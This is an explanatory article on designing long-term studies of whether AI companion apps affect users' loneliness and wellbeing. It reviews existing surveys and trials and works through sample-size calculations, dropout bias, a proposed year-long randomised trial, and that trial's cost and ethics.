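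Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, less connected people again turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

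In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by suggesting that social connection is part of a fairly stable self-image, which chatbots would be unlikely to change. Dunn may be right, but people also fall back on a stable self-image when they can't remember how they felt over a long period, so the broader measure may have missed a real change. The isolation result could also be a fluke, since it comes from a single question.

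Chatbot use increased before isolation did, which is some evidence that the use contributed. But a friendship that fades over eight months could lead someone first to use a chatbot more and then to feel isolated. The researchers asked about breakups, moves and other major events, but few people would think of a fading friendship as an event. Users could also have started to expect more from human company, and so described the same social life as more isolated.

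Zhang and colleagues surveyed their Character.AI users only twice, about a year apart. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. They did find an indirect link, because people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive users at that point reported lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect link of −0.03 for intensity of use and −0.02 each for companionship use and confiding in the chatbot. Someone whose early use was one standard deviation (SD) above average would therefore report wellbeing only 0.02 to 0.03 SD lower through this route.

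The team then added in-person time with other people to the analysis. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives about −0.02. Because the team measured in-person time only in the second survey, this pattern could reflect use displacing time with others or a depression that began in the tenth month.

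To get around this, they simulated how much people had used chatbots between the two surveys by mixing their first and second answers. The link between use and wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first answer. We would expect this if people's current mood affects how much they use chatbots, but also if recent use does more harm than use a year earlier. A third survey halfway through would have been more informative than any simulation.

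Other studies that followed people for several months have found benefits. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes one in which Replika users were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months, although the control group had access to counselling. The users may also have started counting Replika as company. The three-wave study *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt supported by a chatbot in the second wave were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers had planned to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, but the statistical model for doing so didn't converge.

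Even a year-long study is short compared with how long some people keep their AI companions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed data from 467 users who had kept theirs for 19 months on average, though a few very long relationships probably raise that figure. Users with closer bonds felt much more cared for in the relationship but were hardly any less lonely. A study that measured only one of these outcomes could easily give the wrong impression.

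*A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (Pi and Hunter, 2026) reviews 17 studies. Most use the term "longitudinal", but none defines it. Few track how people's behaviour or wellbeing changes during the study, and most only compare before and after. With only two measurements, researchers can't tell a steady decline from a sudden drop followed by a partial recovery.

### The number of people needed

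Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If each group has n people, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For 80% power, the true effect d, also in standard deviations, has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as that error. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80%. Solving for n gives

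n = 2 × 2.8² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives this formula step by step. *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) rounds the 15.7 up to 16 to make the formula easier to remember.

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, d, so detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. If a companion app lowered its users' wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations (SD) a month, their scores on a 0 to 10 scale with an SD of 2 would fall by about a quarter of a point in a year.

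| Length of the trial | Harm so far | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.005 SD | 627,000 |
| 1 month | 0.01 SD | 157,000 |
| 3 months | 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| 6 months | 0.06 SD | 4,360 |
| 1 year | 0.12 SD | 1,090 |
| 2 years | 0.24 SD | 270 |

A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the two-week trial, but it would learn very little. An effect of 0.005 SD is a hundredth of a point on this scale, so the harm would disappear from the results if the app made one user in a hundred rate their life one point more generously. After a year, 24 users in a hundred would have to do so to hide the harm. Unlike a larger trial, a longer one therefore protects against drift, provided that the drift doesn't grow as fast as the harm.

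These numbers apply only if people don't adapt. If their reference point moved halfway towards their circumstances each month, they would never feel more than 0.02 SD worse, and a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group no matter how long it ran. At the slower rate suggested by research on marriage, about 9% a month, they would feel 0.075 SD worse after a year, and about 2,800 people in each group would be enough. A drop in meetings with friends isn't limited in this way, so it would keep getting easier to distinguish from chance.

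Better measurement can reduce the number of people a study needs. If 40% of the variation in people's answers is noise, averaging four answers from each person cuts that noise to a quarter and the total variation to 70% of its original level. The year-long trial then needs about 760 people per group instead of 1,090. Adjusting for each person's starting level reduces the number further.

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, but they estimated the effect on loneliness at only 0.10 SD. By the simple formula, they would have needed nearly 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably. They detected it with about 310 per group because they surveyed everyone at the start and four more times. Even so, an estimate below about 0.09 SD would not have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a study like this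 would detect it only when chance had exaggerated the estimate, so the real effect may well be smaller than 0.10 SD.

Some participants also don't stick to their assigned group. In Zhao and colleagues' two-week group, 19% of those who finished the study used AI at some point when they were supposed to avoid it. This would be a much bigger problem over a year. About a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots, and about a quarter of Folk and Dunn's participants were using chatbots socially at any one time. If a quarter of the people who get the app give it up early on and a quarter of the control group start using a similar one, the difference between the groups could shrink by half. The trial would then need four times as many people, or about 4,400 in each group.

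### When people drop out

In the Character.AI panel, 37% of participants came back after a year. At that rate, a trial that needs 1,090 people per group at the end has to start with about 2,900 per group. Folk and Dunn kept a slightly larger share, with 979 of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey (46%) answering all four.

Recruiting more people replaces the participants who drop out, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if those who drop out differ from those who remain. Suppose the companion app leaves half its users at a wellbeing score of 60 and lowers the other half to 52, an average loss of 4 points, while everyone in the control group stays at 60.

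| Who stays in the app group | Share of unharmed users who stay | Share of harmed users who stay | Average wellbeing of those who stay | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 37% | 37% | 56.0 | 4.0 |
| Mostly the unharmed | 50% | 24% | 57.4 | 2.6 |
| Mostly the harmed | 24% | 50% | 54.6 | 5.4 |

In every row, 37% of users overall stay in the study. The measured harm is a third lower than the true harm if harmed users are too dispirited to fill in another survey, and higher than the true harm if unharmed users are too busy with their friends to do so. Dropout biases the results much less when it depends only on how people felt before the trial, because the two groups then lose the same kinds of people and remain comparable.

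Among the Character.AI users, people with lower wellbeing at the start, single people, and those who used chatbots less intensively were more likely to take the second survey, so comparing the averages from the two surveys is misleading. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 in the second, a drop of 0.35 SD. But by a rough calculation, the 439 were already about 0.2 SD below the full group at the start, other things being equal. More than half of the apparent decline could therefore be due to a change in who answered.

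Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing people with their own starting levels, and they also corrected for dropout. They estimated each person's chance of returning from their first answers and their record of completing studies on the recruitment site, and included a term based on this estimate in their models of wellbeing. The correction can't account for unmeasured changes after the first survey. If some users fell into despair in month six and stopped answering surveys, their first answers wouldn't show it.

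The team lost most of the dropouts because it had no way to contact them. It had recruited participants through the website Prolific, and nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active there, which accounts for about 700 of the 743 people lost. About 92% of those who could still be reached answered. People who leave a paid-survey site may be less willing to answer surveys in general, but asking participants for an email address and a phone number at the start would probably have prevented much of the loss. If 80% of people stayed, the year-long trial could start with about 1,360 in each group instead of 2,900.

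Researchers could also pick a random tenth of the people who drop out and try much harder to reach them, for instance by offering $50 for a five-minute phone call. If the people they reached were doing about as well as those who stayed, the researchers could worry less that losing the others had biased the results.

### One study that could tell the explanations apart

A trial with enough people and enough time could show whether app users rate their lives differently from other people, but not why. To find out why, researchers would have to combine several of the measures discussed so far, because each can fail in a different way.

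Suppose researchers recruit adults who want to try a companion app but don't use one yet. They randomly assign half to get the app now and half to get it a year later. The waiting group gets a puzzle app in the meantime, so they also have something new to do. Both groups answer the same questions equally often.

The researchers would run the chatbot themselves, partly so that they could keep the model the same all year. Zhang and colleagues didn't know what changes Character.AI had made to its chatbots during their study, so they couldn't tell whether these had affected the results. *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships* (2024) calls for longitudinal studies with AI tools that researchers can customise.

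At the start and every three months after that, participants would spend a week answering six prompts a day about their mood and who they were with. That week they would also rate their life as a whole, count the friends they had met in person, and rate the same few vignettes as before, including one about a friend who takes a day to ring back. For each participant, a friend or relative who doesn't know which app she has would say how often they see her and how she seems. At the end of the year, the researchers would randomly choose half of the app users to go without the app for a month.

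The table shows how app users would differ from people on the waiting list after a year and what would happen in the final month. Any harm comes from seeing friends less.

| | No effect | Adaptation | Rescaling that hides harm | Raised standards without loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of life as a whole | Same | Same, perhaps after a dip | Same | Lower |
| Mood during the day | Same | Same, perhaps after a dip | Lower | Same |
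| Ratings of vignettes | Same | Same | Higher | Lower |
| Friends met in person | Same | Fewer | Fewer | Same |
| Friend's report | Same | Sees her less, but she seems fine | Sees her less, and she seems worse | Same |
| A month without the app | Little change | Sees friends more; mood rises, then starts to fade | Sees friends more; mood rises and stays higher | Sees friends as often; rates her life higher as her standards ease |

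Life ratings alone would give the same result in the first three columns. Counting friends separates the first column from the next two. Adaptation and hidden harm are the hardest to tell apart because mood ratings can also drift, and someone who has adapted may judge a vignette by her own lowered expectations.

If both measures fail, only the friend's report would separate the two explanations, and a friend who rarely sees her can't judge her wellbeing very well. The study would make adaptation and rescaling much harder to confuse, but it couldn't always rule one of them out.

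Many cells in the table are marked "same", but a lack of difference is difficult to establish. With 1,090 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about 0.08 SD either way, so the researchers could rule out a large effect on mood but not one of 0.05 SD. Using the vignettes to correct people's ratings of their own lives could double the number of people needed.

The final month would have even less power, because only half of the app users would stop using it. With about 545 people in each half, the researchers could reliably detect effects of 0.17 SD or more. They should find an increase in contact as large as the one in Zhao and colleagues' experiment (0.18 SD), but would probably miss a fall in loneliness like the one in that study (0.10 SD) unless they surveyed people repeatedly.

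Measuring so many things also increases the risk of false alarms. If an app had no effect, researchers who ran six independent tests would have a 26% chance of at least one significant result. They should therefore publish the table before they collect data and say which pattern would count as evidence for which explanation. Pi and Hunter recommend preregistration for the whole field. The results would probably be a mixture, because some users would adapt, others would rescale and many would do neither.

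Answering the same questions repeatedly might change how people live. Someone asked to count her friends every three months may start to call them more often, whichever app she has. If this happened in both groups, the study would underestimate how much the app normally displaces friends. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about people who know that researchers are recording their conversations. To check for this effect, researchers could survey a small part of each group only at the start and end. If the app users surveyed only twice lost more friends than those surveyed every three months, the frequent questions probably helped people keep their friends.

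To include the effects of other people's use, the researchers could give whole colleges access at different times instead of assigning students individually. Students at the same college tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. If the correlation between two students at the same college were only 0.02 and 50 students took part at each, the trial would need about twice as many people as one that assigned students individually.

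### What it would cost and who would be at risk

Zhao and colleagues paid participants $22.25 for completing all their surveys and offered $40 for each week without AI. If the year-long study paid $22.25 for each of its five weeks of questions, 5,900 people would earn at most about $650,000. The final month without the app would add around $90,000. The researchers would also have to pay the friends and their own staff, and cover the cost of running the chatbot. If they needed four times as many people because participants switched groups, payments to participants alone would come to about $3 million. That would be expensive for a university department, but a company that already has the users and the software could do it for less.

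Large, long trials are ethically difficult as well as expensive. Researchers who suspect that a companion app slowly makes people lonelier need a good reason to give it to thousands of people for a year. Recruiting only people who already want the app helps, because most of them could download something similar anyway. Random assignment then delays access for some participants without pushing the app on anyone. However, the results apply only to people who want a companion app, and not to those who gradually start confiding in a general assistant.

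Medical trials often have a rule for stopping early if a treatment proves harmful, but such a rule would offer little protection here. After three months, the harm in the earlier example would be 0.03 SD. Even if all 2,900 people in each group were still taking part, the researchers could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.07 SD. They would notice a large early harm, but they could not reliably detect the slow harm they set out to study until most of it had happened.

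Researchers would also have to watch for participants in danger. If a participant tells the chatbot that she wants to die, they have to get her help, even though this changes the outcome they are measuring. Many ethics committees would probably want them to exclude children and people with serious mental health problems, but these may be the people whom companion apps affect most. Pi and Hunter list children, older adults and people with mental health conditions among the groups whose risks researchers have hardly explored, and Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely. To study these groups, researchers may have to compare existing app users who cut down gradually with those who carry on.

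Taking the app away after a year could hurt people who have become attached to it. The researchers should tell everyone about the final month before they join, let the chatbot say goodbye, and give the app back to anyone in serious distress. Each of these precautions makes the results a little harder to interpret. People who know they will lose the app may hold back from it, and those who ask for it back early are likely to be the most attached.

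Privacy is a problem for friends as well as participants. A friend who reports on a companion user must also consent, and asking for that consent could reveal that the user signed up for a study of AI companions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may disclose more in free conversation than they agreed to share, and they suggest techniques that let researchers analyse data without collecting it all in one place. For example, a participant's phone could count the people she called that week and send the researchers only the total.

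The researchers would also have to tell participants that the app might harm them in ways they wouldn't notice. Participants who read that warning may look for signs of harm and find them, or make a point of seeing their friends. A vaguer warning would affect the results less, but people can't give informed consent to a risk nobody has explained to them.

By the time the results came out, the chatbot would be at least a year old, and companies would have released new ones. It will also become harder to study what happens when people start using AI, Zhao and colleagues point out, because fewer people will remain who don't already use it. Researchers who want a comparison group that has never had a companion app would therefore do better to recruit it soon.
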